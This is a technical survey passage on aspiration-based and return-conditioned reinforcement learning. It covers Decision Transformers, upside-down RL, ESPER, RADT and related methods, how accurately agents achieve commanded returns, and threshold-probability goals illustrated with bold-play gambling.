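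Deep Q-networks often have inaccurate values even when they play well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) compared the returns that DQN agents predicted in six Atari games with the returns they actually got. The predictions were consistently too high, and in some games far too high. One cause is the maximum in the update, which tends to select actions that the agent overrates. If ten actions are equally good and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by 9/11 on average. The agent then passes this error on to earlier states.

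If all the values were too high by the same amount, a maximizer would choose the same actions, but the errors differ between actions and can also change their ranking. In the Atari experiments, scores fell when the overestimation began. Van Hasselt and colleagues reduced the problem by using one network to pick the next action and an older copy of that network to evaluate it, which made the values more accurate and raised the scores in several games. Overestimation is still being studied, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this remedy as only partial.

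Dumas's agents had values that were too low, so a method that lowers estimates wouldn't have solved their problem. But overestimation could also cause problems for aspiration-based agents. A minimum over noisy estimates tends to select an underrated action, for the same reason that a maximum tends to select an overrated one. An agent that learns the values of both maximizing and minimizing from such estimates may therefore learn feasibility intervals that are too wide at both ends and accept targets that it can't meet.

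### What the proofs cover

Dumas's consistency proof for rescaling assumes that the values and both bounds are exact and that the agent's mix of actions matches its aspiration. It doesn't show that training ever produces such values, and in the experiments training mostly didn't produce them.

With a fixed λ, by contrast, learning provably converges if the agent uses a table, but the designer doesn't choose the return it converges to. The two-bound design could in principle both converge and meet a chosen target. In a small world with a table, each bound converges to its exact value given enough varied experience, and rescaling between exact bounds meets any target that lies between them. The convergence proof doesn't apply to neural networks, which all of Dumas's reported experiments used. The results therefore don't contradict either proof, but they show how hard the exactness assumption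 is to satisfy in practice.

### The turn to planning

In *SatisfIA*, its call for participants in AI Safety Camp, the project still planned to study mostly variants of reinforcement learning. Heitzig then moved the project away from learning, partly because of the trouble with it and partly because of discussions with other researchers, comments from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and proposals for AI systems that are safe by design.

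When a learning agent missed its target, it was hard to tell whether the cause was the decision rule or the values it used. According to *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, Heitzig adapted existing planning algorithms to use aspirations, and they worked much better.

Learning remained on the project's list of methods, and several team members work on deep reinforcement learning. The closest existing design the researchers know of is the Decision Transformer, in which a neural network learns to predict actions that lead to a requested return. They see their planning approach as a complement to it.

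## How return-conditioned policies work and where chance misleads them

The Decision Transformer is a return-conditioned policy. It learns from recorded episodes which actions came before which returns. When a user asks for a certain return, it acts as the recorded agents did in episodes that ended with that return. Such policies don't estimate what actions are worth, so they avoid the learned values that caused Dumas's agents so much trouble. But they treat a lucky episode as an example of how to act, so when chance affects outcomes, they can end up far from the return the user asked for.

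### Training and commanding

The designer labels each step of every recorded episode with the return from that step to the end. A model, usually a neural network, then learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the label. Training minimizes

L(π) = −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, Rₜ)

where Rₜ is the label and the sum runs over all steps of all episodes. This is supervised learning, the kind of training that image classifiers use. The correct answers are in the data and stay the same throughout, whereas in Q-learning the value that the agent learns toward keeps changing.

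To run the policy, the user commands a return. The agent enters the command and the current state into the model and draws an action. After acting, it subtracts the resulting reward from the command (a hard update).

Suppose the garden robot's data come from a robot that tossed a fair coin at every choice. In eight episodes, on average, that robot sweeps four times for a return of 3, finds the gate shut twice for a return of 1, picks the small tree once for 3 and picks the large tree once for 9. If the user commands 9, the only episode with that return starts with walking, so the garden robot walks. It gets 1, has 8 left to collect, and picks the large tree if the gate is open. Its average return is 1 + ½ × 8 = 5, which is the highest possible average but well below 9.

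If the user commands 3, the robot sweeps in four of the five matching episodes. The policy therefore sweeps with probability 4/5 and otherwise walks and looks for the small tree, for an average return of 4/5 × 3 + 1/5 × 2 = 2.8. A command of 4 matches no episode, although the planning algorithm can easily achieve an average of 4. A neural network would still output an action, but it would have to extrapolate from other returns.

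### Origins

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2019 as upside-down reinforcement learning, so called because the return becomes an input. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues built working agents from it in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A command consists of a desired return and the number of steps allowed to collect it. The agent gathers its own data, sets new commands based on its best episodes so far, and trains again on the results, so the commands serve to raise the return rather than limit it.

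Kumar, Peng and Levine published *Reward-Conditioned Policies* in the same year. Their agents also gather data as they learn, but the command has no deadline. Chen and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer in 2021. It learns offline, from a fixed set of episodes, without acting in the world. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and takes into account earlier states, actions and remaining returns as well as the current state. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) treats the Decision Transformer as essentially a single round of upside-down reinforcement learning. A later version, the Online Decision Transformer, adds rounds with new data.

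In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) put many of these methods into a common framework, reinforcement learning via supervised learning. In their version, the command is either a goal or the average reward over the remaining steps. They found that a plain two-layer network can do better than a transformer with much less computation.

Users of the offline methods often command the highest return in the data because they want as much reward as possible. They could instead command a moderate return, which makes these methods relevant to aspiration-based learning.

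### What an ideal learner does

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the policy has a simple formula. Write β(a|s) for the probability that the recorded agent took action a in state s, and P(R|s,a) for the probability that return R followed. In state s, the share of episodes with both this action and this return is β(a|s) P(R|s,a). Dividing by the share of episodes with return R gives Bayes' rule:

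π(a|s,R) = β(a|s) P(R|s,a) / P(R|s)

An action is therefore more likely the more often the recorded agent took it and the more often it led to R.

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action that always gives a reward of 5 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. The two actions are equally common in the data. The gamble's expected reward is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.

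| Command | Probability of safe action | Probability of gamble | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −8 |
| −10 | 0 | 1 | −8 |

A command of 5 works because only the safe action ever returns 5. With a command of 10, the weights are ½ × 0 for the safe action and ½ × 0.1 for the gamble, so the agent always gambles. The nine losses for every win don't affect the calculation, because they are labeled with a different return. More data wouldn't change this, since the gamble would still sometimes return 10 and the safe action never would.

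An agent could achieve any average return from −8 to 5 by mixing the two actions. The ideal return-conditioned agent only achieves an average of −8 or 5, because no command in the data makes it mix them.

### A gambling test and a repair

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested this weakness with a game that has one safe action and two gambles. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One of the gambles also gives 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. The data come from a policy that picks all three actions equally often. Among the episodes with a reward of 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used this gamble. An ideal learner given a command of 1 copies these proportions and averages ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2.5 ≈ −0.17, even though the safe action would always give the reward of 1 that the user asked for.

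The paper proves which commands a policy of this kind can fulfill every time. Among the recorded episodes with the commanded outcome, the next state must have had its normal probabilities, given everything that had happened so far. In the game, the return breaks this condition because the gamble normally pays 1 half the time, but it always paid 1 in the episodes with a return of 1.

The proof compares the episodes that had the commanded outcome with the episodes the trained policy produces. The probability of an episode is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the world's transition probabilities. The trained policy copies the actions from the episodes with the commanded outcome. If the transitions in those episodes also occurred at their usual rates, running the policy produces the same mix of episodes, all with the commanded outcome. An earlier draft assumed that the policy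 could ignore the past, but Yang and colleagues found a counterexample. The corrected theorem requires a policy that uses the history of the whole episode, although policies without memory worked well in the experiments.

The repair, called ESPER, replaces each episode's return with a number that doesn't depend on luck. It has three stages:

1. A neural network sorts the episodes into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes clusters that help a second network predict the world's next state.
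2. Another network learns the average return in each cluster.
3. The policy trains as before, but with these averages as labels.

In the example with the safe action and the gamble, each action would ideally get its own cluster, with labels of 5 and −8. Nobody could then command 10 by mistake, and a command of −8 would yield −8 on average. The command would refer to the expected return, as an aspiration does. Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected returns in worlds with chance. But the labels would still cover only the kinds of behavior in the data. An equal mix of the two actions would yield −1.5 on average, yet −1.5 would not be a label unless some of the data came from an agent that mixed them.

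Paster and colleagues also tried two harder games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to block the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half of the data come from a strong player and half from one that always plays in that column. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. In a short version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the agent scores 1 if it builds a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The table shows the best average score each method reached with a simple network, where 1 is the maximum. CQL is an established offline method that learns deliberately cautious value estimates.

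| Game | Return as label | ESPER | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The scores with transformers were similar, but the paper gives two conflicting figures for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four, 0.8 in a table and at most 0.2 in the text. The simple network's score of 0.24 is more consistent with the lower figure. In the game 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them, as the formula would suggest. ESPER came closer to the commanded return with more data.

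ESPER also has drawbacks. It needs a reasonably good model of how the world responds, and training its two networks against each other can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add that methods with new labels may receive commands at run time that match none of the labels. For example, suppose one cluster contains the episodes in which the garden robot walks and then picks the large tree if it can, with an average of 5. The robot walks, gets 1 and subtracts it, which leaves a command of 4. But once the gate is open, the cluster's average is 8, and no tree is worth 4. Subtraction fails here, as in the planning algorithm, because the remaining target should depend on whether the robot was lucky.

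Wang and colleagues keep the original labels and add a critic, a network that estimates the average and the spread of the return after each action. Training penalizes the policy for actions whose estimated average is far from the commanded return. A setting can penalize shortfalls more than overshoots, which moves the goal from matching the commanded return toward achieving at least that much. With the critic, the method again depends on learned values being accurate.

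### When the commanded return is within reach

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved how far an ideal learner can fall short of a command. They consider episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and make three assumptions:

- At every step, the reward and the next state are the usual ones for that state and action, except with probability at most ε.
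- A share of at least α of the recorded episodes from the starting state had exactly the commanded return.
- The agent subtracts each reward from the command.

If R is the commanded return and E[G] the average that the agent achieves, then

R − E[G] ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

In a deterministic environment, ε is 0 and the agent exactly achieves any commanded return that occurs in the data. This is because every action it copies leads to exactly the remaining return.

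The bound grows quickly with chance. With ten steps and a command that one episode in ten achieved, it is 0.12 for ε = 0.0001. For ε = 0.01 it is 12, which is uninformative because the return can't exceed 10. The bound is still tight up to a constant factor, as some very simple worlds show.

In one of these worlds, a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, a bad action does so with probability 0.01, and the reward is otherwise 0. (The general example uses 1 − ε and ε.) The agent that generated the data took the good action only 1% of the time. Returns of 1 from the good action therefore make up 0.01 × 0.99 of the data, and those from the bad action make up 0.99 × 0.01. These shares are equal, so an agent commanded to get 1 picks each action half the time and averages 0.5 instead of 0.99. The only other possible command, 0, makes it pick the bad action almost every time. This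 world is nearly deterministic, but returns of 1 are so rare in the data that half of them come from lucky outcomes of the bad action.

The theorem limits only the shortfall, but an agent with a target for its expected return must also avoid overshooting. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to errors in both directions and to commands for two quantities at once, a reward and a safety cost. Its theorem splits the gap between the achieved and commanded totals into a random error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n recorded episodes, and a bias that depends on the command. Four times as much data would halve the random error but not the bias.

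The theorem assumes a nearly deterministic world but allows small variations in the rewards. It requires the returns in the data to have a positive density at the commanded return, rather than counting exact matches, because an exact match has probability zero when rewards can take any value. It also requires a model that can represent the ideal policy closely and whose training behaves regularly. Those conditions are hard to check for a large transformer.

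### Reaching the maximum takes more

Meeting a command and earning the highest possible return are separate problems. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world, an ideal learner reaches the maximum return if the user commands exactly that return and some recorded episodes achieved it. The user therefore has to know the maximum in advance. Q-learning doesn't require this, works when outcomes depend on chance, and needs data only on the individual steps, not whole episodes that reached the maximum.

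Return-conditioned policies can fail when a good plan combines parts of different episodes. Suppose some recorded agents started at the front door and reached the kitchen, but never opened the fridge. Others started in the garage, went to the kitchen and opened the fridge for a reward of 1. The data include every step from the front door to the fridge, but no episode that began at the front door earned a reward, so a target return of 1 there matches no recorded episode. With a target of 0, the agent copies the agents that left the fridge shut. Q-learning would combine the two halves, because it gives the kitchen the same value however the agent got there.

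The problem in this example also affects agents with moderate goals. A return of 1 is feasible from the front door, and the data are enough to work out how to get it, but the ideal learner can't act on the command to achieve that return.

Even when the data contain the best return, it can be extremely rare. In another deterministic example, the first action leads either to a rich branch, where one action gives a reward of 1 per step, or to a poor branch, where one action gives ½ per step. The recorded agent takes the rewarded action 10% of the time in the rich branch and 50% of the time in the poor one. Collecting a return of k requires taking that action k times in the rich branch, with probability proportional to 0.1ᵏ. In the poor branch it requires 2k times, but the probability is proportional to 0.25ᵏ, which is larger. Conditioning on any positive return that both branches can produce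 therefore makes the policy favor the poor one. Over H steps, only returns above H/2 make it choose the rich branch, and seeing one takes on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes, or ten billion for 20 steps.

Neural networks could in principle do better by generalizing from more common returns. To test this, Brandfonbrener and colleagues used data from a random walk to train policies to move a point across a plane to a goal region. When a ring around the goal carried a penalty, few if any recorded episodes had a positive return, and the return-conditioned methods never learned to achieve one. When the reward rose gradually toward the goal, these methods did well, though not as well as the best value-based method.

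Value-based methods did better than the Decision Transformer on most standard benchmark datasets. The Decision Transformer did better on one with only 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen, which were good but covered few situations. None of these tasks involved chance, so the results concern only coverage.

### Training on its own episodes

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) showed in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that repeated rounds of gathering data don't solve the problem when chance is involved, even though new data can fill gaps in coverage. In their setting, the command specifies an outcome and a deadline, and the agent should maximize the probability of fulfilling it. The outcome can be a return if the state includes a running total of the rewards.

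Their example has two outcomes, 0 and 1, and two actions, also called 0 and 1. Each action leads to the matching outcome with probability 0.6 and to the other with probability 0.4. The user commands each outcome half the time. The best policy always takes the action that matches the command and succeeds 60% of the time.

Suppose the agent starts with this policy, records its episodes and trains on them. The two actions are equally common, and of the episodes that ended in outcome 1, 60% used action 1 and 40% used action 0. The new policy therefore takes the matching action only 60% of the time. It succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, down from 0.6 before training. Later rounds change nothing, because the two actions remain equally common overall and the percentages stay the same. "Diverge" in the title thus means that the agent doesn't approach the best policy, even though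 in this example its policy stops changing after one round.

More generally, repeated training can't approach the best policy whenever two commands call for different actions at the last step and every action has some chance of fulfilling either command. The agent relabels each failed attempt with the command it did fulfill, so the training data for each command include actions that fulfilled it only by luck.

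In a deterministic world, by contrast, repeated training converges to a policy that fulfills every command that can be fulfilled. In 2025, Štrupl and colleagues found that if a world is close enough to deterministic, the success rate after any fixed number of training rounds is close to the best possible. In less deterministic worlds, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can make the success rate change abruptly.

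Similar stability near deterministic worlds has been proved for an unlimited number of rounds in two special cases, one of which is when the deterministic world has only one best policy. If the agent mixes a little random action into its policy after every round, the result holds without these restrictions. The Online Decision Transformer does something similar by encouraging randomness during training. All of these results assume a finite world and unlimited data in every round. They concern fulfilling commands, so they don't show that the agent will discover which return is the highest.

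## How closely achieved returns follow commanded returns

A return-conditioned policy is accurate if the return it achieves stays close to the commanded one, whether the command is low, middling or high. Most papers on these policies instead report the best score obtained by commanding a high return. An agent that always maximizes return does well on that test, but it is useless to someone who wants a lower return. Randomness in the environment can mislead even an ideal learner, but most of the tests described here use simulated environments with little or no randomness, so the gaps between commanded and achieved returns need other explanations.

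### Measuring accuracy

To measure accuracy, a tester runs the policy many times for each of a range of commanded returns and averages the returns achieved for each. A common summary is the root mean squared error between these averages and the commanded returns, which Dumas used for the Q-learning agents.

Plotting achieved return against commanded return shows more than a single summary number does. A perfectly accurate policy follows the diagonal. Where the curve is flat, the policy gets the same return whatever the command, and where it slopes downward, higher commands produce lower returns. Many curves follow the diagonal and then level off because the policy has reached the highest return it can achieve. A high correlation between commanded and achieved returns doesn't guarantee accuracy. If commands of 0, 50 and 100 yield returns of 60, 70 and 80, the correlation is perfect, but the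 errors are 60, 20 and 20.

A policy that ignores the command and always returns 50 is a useful baseline. If many commands are spread evenly from 0 to 100, its root mean squared error is about 29. With seven evenly spaced commands over the same range, its mean absolute error is also about 29. An error near 29 in either case is therefore no evidence that a policy follows commands.

### Early measurements

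Much of this work uses D4RL, a benchmark with recorded episodes of simulated robots that run or hop. Scores are scaled so that random behavior gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Each robot has three main datasets. "Medium" contains episodes from a single partly trained policy, "medium-replay" contains everything a learner did while training to that level, and "medium-expert" contains equal amounts of medium and expert behavior.

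In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained their network on medium-replay robot data and on four Atari games, then varied the commanded return over a wide range. Achieved and commanded returns were highly correlated on every task, and almost equal on Pong and on two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In Seaquest, the user could command more than the best recorded return, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the network can sometimes extrapolate. But its best score there was 2.5 on a scale where a professional player gets 100, so going beyond the data didn't require much skill.

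Two years earlier, *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* had similarly reported that trained agents adjust their behavior when the commanded return changes. However, the agent keeps only its best episodes, so it sees low returns only early in training, and the paper warns that by the end of training it may not reliably obey commands for low returns. *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2022) added a marker to the commands for "more than", "less than" or "exactly" the stated return. Agents learned to follow such commands in a six-armed bandit and in CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart.

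*Waypoint Transformer* (2023) repeated a test from *RvS* that compares achieved returns with commanded returns. It used Walker's medium-expert data, whose returns form two clusters, around scores of 80 and 110. The RvS policy failed to follow commands from 30 to 60. The Waypoint Transformer, which uses intermediate targets, did better in that range. Both methods failed between 70 and 100, a range that includes most of the gap between the clusters. The paper does not determine why these failures occur.

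### Why the curve leaves the diagonal

Sparse data is a likely reason in that case. A policy that copies episodes with a score of 95 has almost nothing to copy if the recorded agents scored about 80 or about 110. Choosing between the two recorded policies by a fair coin toss would give an average score of 95, but return-conditioned training doesn't search for such mixtures.

Training doesn't determine how the network should respond to commands for returns beyond those in the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a command that is too high may take the network outside the range it has learned, and that a low command may make the agent imitate mediocre episodes. The second effect is what a user wants if they are aiming for a moderate return.

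Even with enough data, the network may ignore the commanded return. A transformer's attention gives each input a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so more weight on states and actions leaves less for the return. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) examined these weights in a Decision Transformer that controlled Ant, a four-legged robot, and found that most of the weight went to states and very little to the remaining return.

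A possible explanation is that the network can predict the recorded actions without the return. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer history helps the transformer by letting it identify which policy produced the episode. If the last few steps show that an expert produced it, the return adds little to the prediction, even though the user relies on the return to change the agent's behavior.

Subtracting rewards from the command should correct errors, but only if the network's actions depend on the updated command. Suppose the user commands 50 over ten steps and the agent collects 10 at every step. After five steps the remaining command is 0, and after ten it is −50. Tanaka and colleagues found much the same pattern in Ant. For every target they tried, the remaining return fell almost in a straight line and ended far below zero.

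Each reward is subtracted from the command, so a negative reward raises it. If an agent is told to get the maximum return and first loses 20, its new command is 20 more than the maximum. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* found this problem in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and avoided it by capping the command at an estimate of the highest possible return.

### Making the network use the command

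The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT) processes the returns separately from the states and actions, then combines them in two ways:

- One component applies attention only to the remaining returns from recent steps. The weights still add up to 1, but none of them can go to a state or an action.
- The other works on one step at a time. It standardizes the vector x that represents a state or an action, then computes (1 + γ) ⊗ x + β, where ⊗ multiplies entry by entry. Two small networks calculate γ and β from the remaining return at that step, so the return directly changes how the network represents the state.

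Tanaka and colleagues tested seven evenly spaced commands for each task, leaving out the most extreme returns in the data. They rescaled the lowest command to 0 and the highest to 100. The average absolute errors over four robots were:

| Data | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Medium-expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 28.5 | 20.0 |

RADT had a smaller error than the Decision Transformer on all twelve robot datasets and cut the overall average error by about 45%. With medium data, the Decision Transformer did no better than the yardstick policy that always returns 50. Those data come from a single policy, so the returns probably differ little, and the rescaling magnifies small misses. For HalfCheetah with medium data, RADT only reduced the error from 36.9 to 36.3.

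On Atari, RADT roughly halved the errors in Breakout, Pong and Seaquest, to between 10 and 21. In Qbert, the Decision Transformer's average error was 184, nearly twice the full range of commanded returns, and RADT reduced it to 41. Tanaka and colleagues also removed one component at a time in tests with medium-replay data, and removing the step-by-step component increased the error more. RADT's error averaged 0.32 times the Decision Transformer's with both components, 0.41 times without the attention component and 0.58 times without the step-by-step component.

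### Checking actions against learned values

RADT makes the network's actions depend more on the command, but it doesn't check what return an action is likely to produce. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds this check. Its system, Doctor, samples several commands close to the user's and generates one action for each. A critic trained on the same data estimates the value of each action, and the agent takes the one whose value is closest to the original command.

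If the best candidate's true value is ρ away from the command and the critic's estimates are off by at most ε, the chosen action's true value is at most ρ + 2ε from the command. The best candidate's estimate is within ρ + ε of the command, the chosen action's estimate is at least as close, and its true value can differ from that estimate by another ε. More candidates reduce ρ but not ε. With a command of 50, a best candidate worth 47 and critic errors of up to 4, the chosen action is worth between 39 and 61.

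This bound applies to a single decision. Pei and colleagues note that it doesn't control chance events or the accumulation of errors over an episode. The bound also defines an action's value as the return if the agent does as well as possible afterward. Suppose an agent can take 0 or 1 in each of ten rounds and wants a total of 5. With an exact critic that uses this definition, taking 0 in the first round has a value of 9 and taking 1 has a value of 10, so the agent takes 0 because 9 is closer to 5. It ends up taking 0 in each of the first five rounds and 1 in each of the last five. The total is 5, but the agent behaves as extremely as the apple harvester that minimized the extremity of its rewards.

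With medium data, the check reduced the average absolute error from 26.2 to 16.2 for HalfCheetah, from 12.9 to 10.4 for Hopper and from 28.6 to 12.0 for Walker. When Pei and colleagues removed the best episodes from the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker, Doctor's achieved returns were closer to the commanded returns than the Decision Transformer's were, including for commands near and above the best remaining return.

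Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, use a critic during training instead. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, trains the network to choose actions with higher estimated values when the commanded return is higher. At each training step, the network predicts one action for the recorded return and another for the same return plus a random amount δ. It receives a penalty only if δ is positive and the critic's estimate is lower for the second action, or δ is negative and the estimate is higher. The penalty equals the difference between the two estimates. The network also trains on recorded actions as usual.

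The penalty only requires returns to rise with the command. A policy that always returned 20 more than the command would fully meet this requirement, so it has to learn the right level of return by imitating the recorded episodes. But because the critic only has to rank actions correctly, the method is less sensitive to the inaccurate values that hampered Dumas's agents.

The critic also has to keep learning. When Yang and Zhang froze it after initial training, the average error with medium data rose from 9.2 to 28.0. Most of the increase was at low commanded returns, where the simulated robots often failed within the first few steps and scored almost nothing. A robot can get a low return by running slowly or by falling over, and the commanded return doesn't specify which. With a critic that kept learning, HalfCheetah ran more slowly for low commands and faster for high ones.

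### High scores and accurate responses

Yang and Zhang compared six methods on nine datasets, three for each of three robots. They raised the commanded return from random to expert level in steps of 100 points and averaged 30 runs per command. The table lists the root mean squared error and the usual best score for the five methods with complete scores. Decision ConvFormer replaces attention with a simpler operation on neighboring steps, while QT and QCS use a critic to push the network toward high-value actions.

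| Method | Average best score | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 82.2 | 17.9 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS score much higher than the Decision Transformer but follow commands worse than a policy that always returns 50. For Walker with medium-expert data, QT has a best score of 112.6 and an error of 63.7, close to the 69 of a policy that always scored 112.6. Wang and colleagues' critic, which penalizes shortfalls more heavily, also serves mainly to raise the score. RADT and Doctor, by contrast, are designed to match low and middling commands too. Tanaka and colleagues, for example, want game opponents for players of every level. Q-ALIGN DT is designed for both high scores and accurate command-following, and its results show that the two are compatible.

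The errors in this table can be large even if a model matches every command within its range, because the commands go up to expert level whether or not the data do. With HalfCheetah's medium data, the Decision Transformer's best score is 42.6. Its error would be 25.1 if it matched every command up to that score and scored 42.6 for higher commands, and 29.8 if it scored 42.6 whatever the command. The reported error is 29.2, close to the second case. Q-ALIGN DT reaches 65.3 on the same data, and matching every command up to that score would give an error of 11.8. Its reported error is 12.4, so most of it may come from commands above the model's range.

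### Relying on a moderate command

An ordinary Decision Transformer can't be relied on to achieve a moderate return on command. The newer methods come much closer when the data contain many episodes around the commanded return and the environment is nearly deterministic, but their accuracy varies too much between tasks to be assumed. RADT's own paper reports an error of 1.8 for HalfCheetah with medium-replay data. When Yang and Zhang retrained it with the official code and tested their wider range of commands, the error was 50, compared with 58 for a robot that always scores 0. Either the retraining went badly or the network responded poorly to commands outside the range of the data, and we can't tell which from the figures.

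Accuracy can also vary between trained models. Wachi and colleagues tested Decision Transformers that take a commanded safety cost as well as a commanded return. Depending on the task and the trained model, some exceeded the commanded cost, some stayed needlessly far below it, and some did both at different commands. A user who treats the commanded cost as a safety limit may therefore get a policy that exceeds it.

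Unlike the planning algorithm, none of these methods works out whether a command is feasible. In a small maze where the reward grows as the agent gets closer to a goal, Doctor achieved returns of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2 for commands of 10, 40 and 80. The lowest command may have been impossible, because the agent earns some reward at every step wherever it is. To get only 10 over the 300 steps, it would have to stay about 3.4 units away from the goal, and the maze may be too small for that.

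A command can be useful even if it only pushes behavior in the right direction. In a simulation of medical treatment, Pei and colleagues commanded 40% and then 80% of the highest return in the data. Compared with plain imitation, the lower command improved returns by 22% and cut harmful events by 52%, while the higher one improved returns by 65% and cut harmful events by 40%. A clinician could use such a setting to choose between higher returns and fewer harmful events, but these figures don't show that either command produced the return it specified.

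If the achieved return rises steadily with the commanded return, a user can measure the relationship and choose the command that yields the desired return. Yang and Zhang did something similar when they used a HalfCheetah policy, trained only to run fast, to hold chosen speeds between 0 and 3. They tried 40 commands for each end of the range, kept the best one, and interpolated between the two. The average penalty, mostly for deviating from the chosen speed, was about 0.7 per step for Q-ALIGN DT and 3.8 for the Decision Transformer with the same calibration. Calibration can't fix a policy that barely responds to its command. It also requires trial runs in the environment where the agent will act, which learning from recorded data is often meant to avoid.

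## Maximizing the probability of reaching a threshold

An agent with a threshold-probability criterion maximizes P(G ≥ τ), the probability that its return G reaches a threshold τ. *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2011) gives the example of someone driving to the airport, who cares more about catching the plane than about the average journey time.

### The amount still needed

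An agent trying to reach a threshold needs to consider the rewards it has already received. An agent maximizing its expected return can ignore them, because they add the same amount to every option. In an example from Xu and Mannor, the threshold is 0, and the first step brings +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that brings +1 or −2 with equal probability. It reaches the threshold half the time if it always takes the safe action, and also if it always gambles. But if it takes the safe action after +1 and gambles after −1, it succeeds with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.75.

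The state therefore has to include the amount still needed, x, which starts at τ. If F(s,x) is the highest possible probability of success from state s, then

F(s, x) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) F(s′, x − r)

where r is the reward for the step. At the end of the episode, F is 1 if x ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. In the example, F is 1 after a first reward of +1 and ½ after −1, which gives 0.75 at the start. With a discount factor γ, the new amount is (x − r)/γ.

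This is the hard update, and it is exactly right here, although it gives the wrong average when an agent has a target for its expected return. A run reaches τ if and only if the remaining rewards add up to at least the amount still needed, and a good result in one run can't make up for a bad one in another.

Xu and Mannor prove that no other information about the past improves the probability of success. Randomizing doesn't improve it either. A randomized policy's success probability is an average of the success probabilities of deterministic policies, so at least one of those policies does at least as well.

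Tracking the running total of rewards requires a larger table. If an episode has 10 steps and each reward is a whole number of euros between −5 and 5, the total can take 101 values, so the agent needs up to 101 times as many states. If rewards can be any whole number of cents in that range, it needs up to 10,001 times as many.

### Bold play

Some of the earliest results on this criterion come from the study of gambling. Suppose a gambler has 5 units, wants 10, and can place even-money bets that she wins with probability 0.4. Her probability of success is 0.4 if she stakes everything at once, but about 0.116 if she bets one unit at a time until she has 10 or nothing.

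To see where the second number comes from, let f(k) be her probability of success with k units. Then f(k) = 0.4 f(k + 1) + 0.6 f(k − 1), so each additional unit raises her chances by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as much as the one before. Adding up these increases gives

f(5) = (1.5⁵ − 1) / (1.5¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 0.116

The small bets do worse because the gambler stakes more money in total at bad odds. Each unit staked loses 0.2 units on average. A gambler who bets one unit at a time places about 19 bets and loses 3.8 of her 5 units on average. Staking everything takes one bet and loses 1 unit on average. The disadvantage of small bets grows with the number of units. With 10 units in hand and 20 wanted, one-unit bets succeed less than 2% of the time, while staking everything still succeeds 40% of the time.

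In bold play, the gambler always stakes everything she has or the amount she still needs, whichever is smaller. Suppose she has three quarters of her target and a 0.4 chance of winning each bet. She stakes one quarter of the target. If she loses, she has half the target left and stakes it all, so her chance of reaching the target is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analyzed bold play in their 1965 book on gambling strategies. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* works through the proof that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are against the gambler.

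Favorable odds change the advice completely:

| Chance of winning a bet | Stake everything | One unit at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.116 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.884 |

When the odds favor the gambler and bets have to be whole units, betting one unit at a time is optimal. If she can instead make her bets as small as she likes, she can bring her probability of success as close to 1 as she likes.

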